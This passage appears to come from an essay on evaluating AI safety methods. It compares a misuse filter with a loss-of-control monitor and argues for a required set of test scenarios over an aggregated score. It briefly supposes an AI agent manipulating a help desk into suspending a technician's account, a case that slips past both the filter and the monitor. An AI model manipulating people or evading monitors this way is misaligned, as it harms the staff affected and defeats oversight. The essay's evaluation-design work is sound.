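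In the invented example from the beginning of this comparison, the filter stopped 90% of misuse attempts and 10% of loss-of-control attempts, and the monitor stopped 20% and 70%. A laboratory that had to test both scenarios could also try the two methods together. If their failures are independent, both would miss 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of misuse attempts and 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of loss-of-control attempts. Together they would stop 92% and 73%, which is better than either alone in both scenarios. Apart from the extra cost, a buyer could choose the combination without deciding how much weight to give misuse relative to loss of control.

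A required set also needs less agreement than a ranking. The three experts whose votes formed a cycle can't jointly rank A, B and C, but they can agree that all three belong among the tests. If the rule is to include any scenario that a credible estimate puts above $100 million a year, A, B and C qualify and D doesn't, and nobody has to settle where A's probability falls between 0.1% and 10%. Someone still has to decide which estimates are credible, and a loose standard would make the set too long to use.

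The editors of a set can keep it short by asking whether a safety method could pass the existing tests but fail each new scenario. A scenario belongs in the set if a good filter and a good monitor would both miss it, as they might miss an agent that persuades the help desk to suspend the technician's account. ATT&CK's editors use a similar rule when they ask whether defenders would detect a new behaviour differently. The set should cover misuse, accidents and loss of control, and include both real and hypothetical cases. It should also include at least one slow failure if anyone can devise a workable test for it.

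Risk models can still show which step in a scenario contributes most to the uncertainty, and therefore which test would be most informative. They can also help a hospital or a government choose its own weights after seeing the results.

A required set of scenarios is therefore better than a ranking for testing safety methods, provided that nobody adds up the results. A developer that passes nine tests out of ten will be tempted to advertise a score of 90%. That score is itself a ranking, because it weights every scenario equally and so treats the bioweapon as no worse than the deleted scans. Publishing each result separately lets the people exposed to the risk judge how much each scenario matters.
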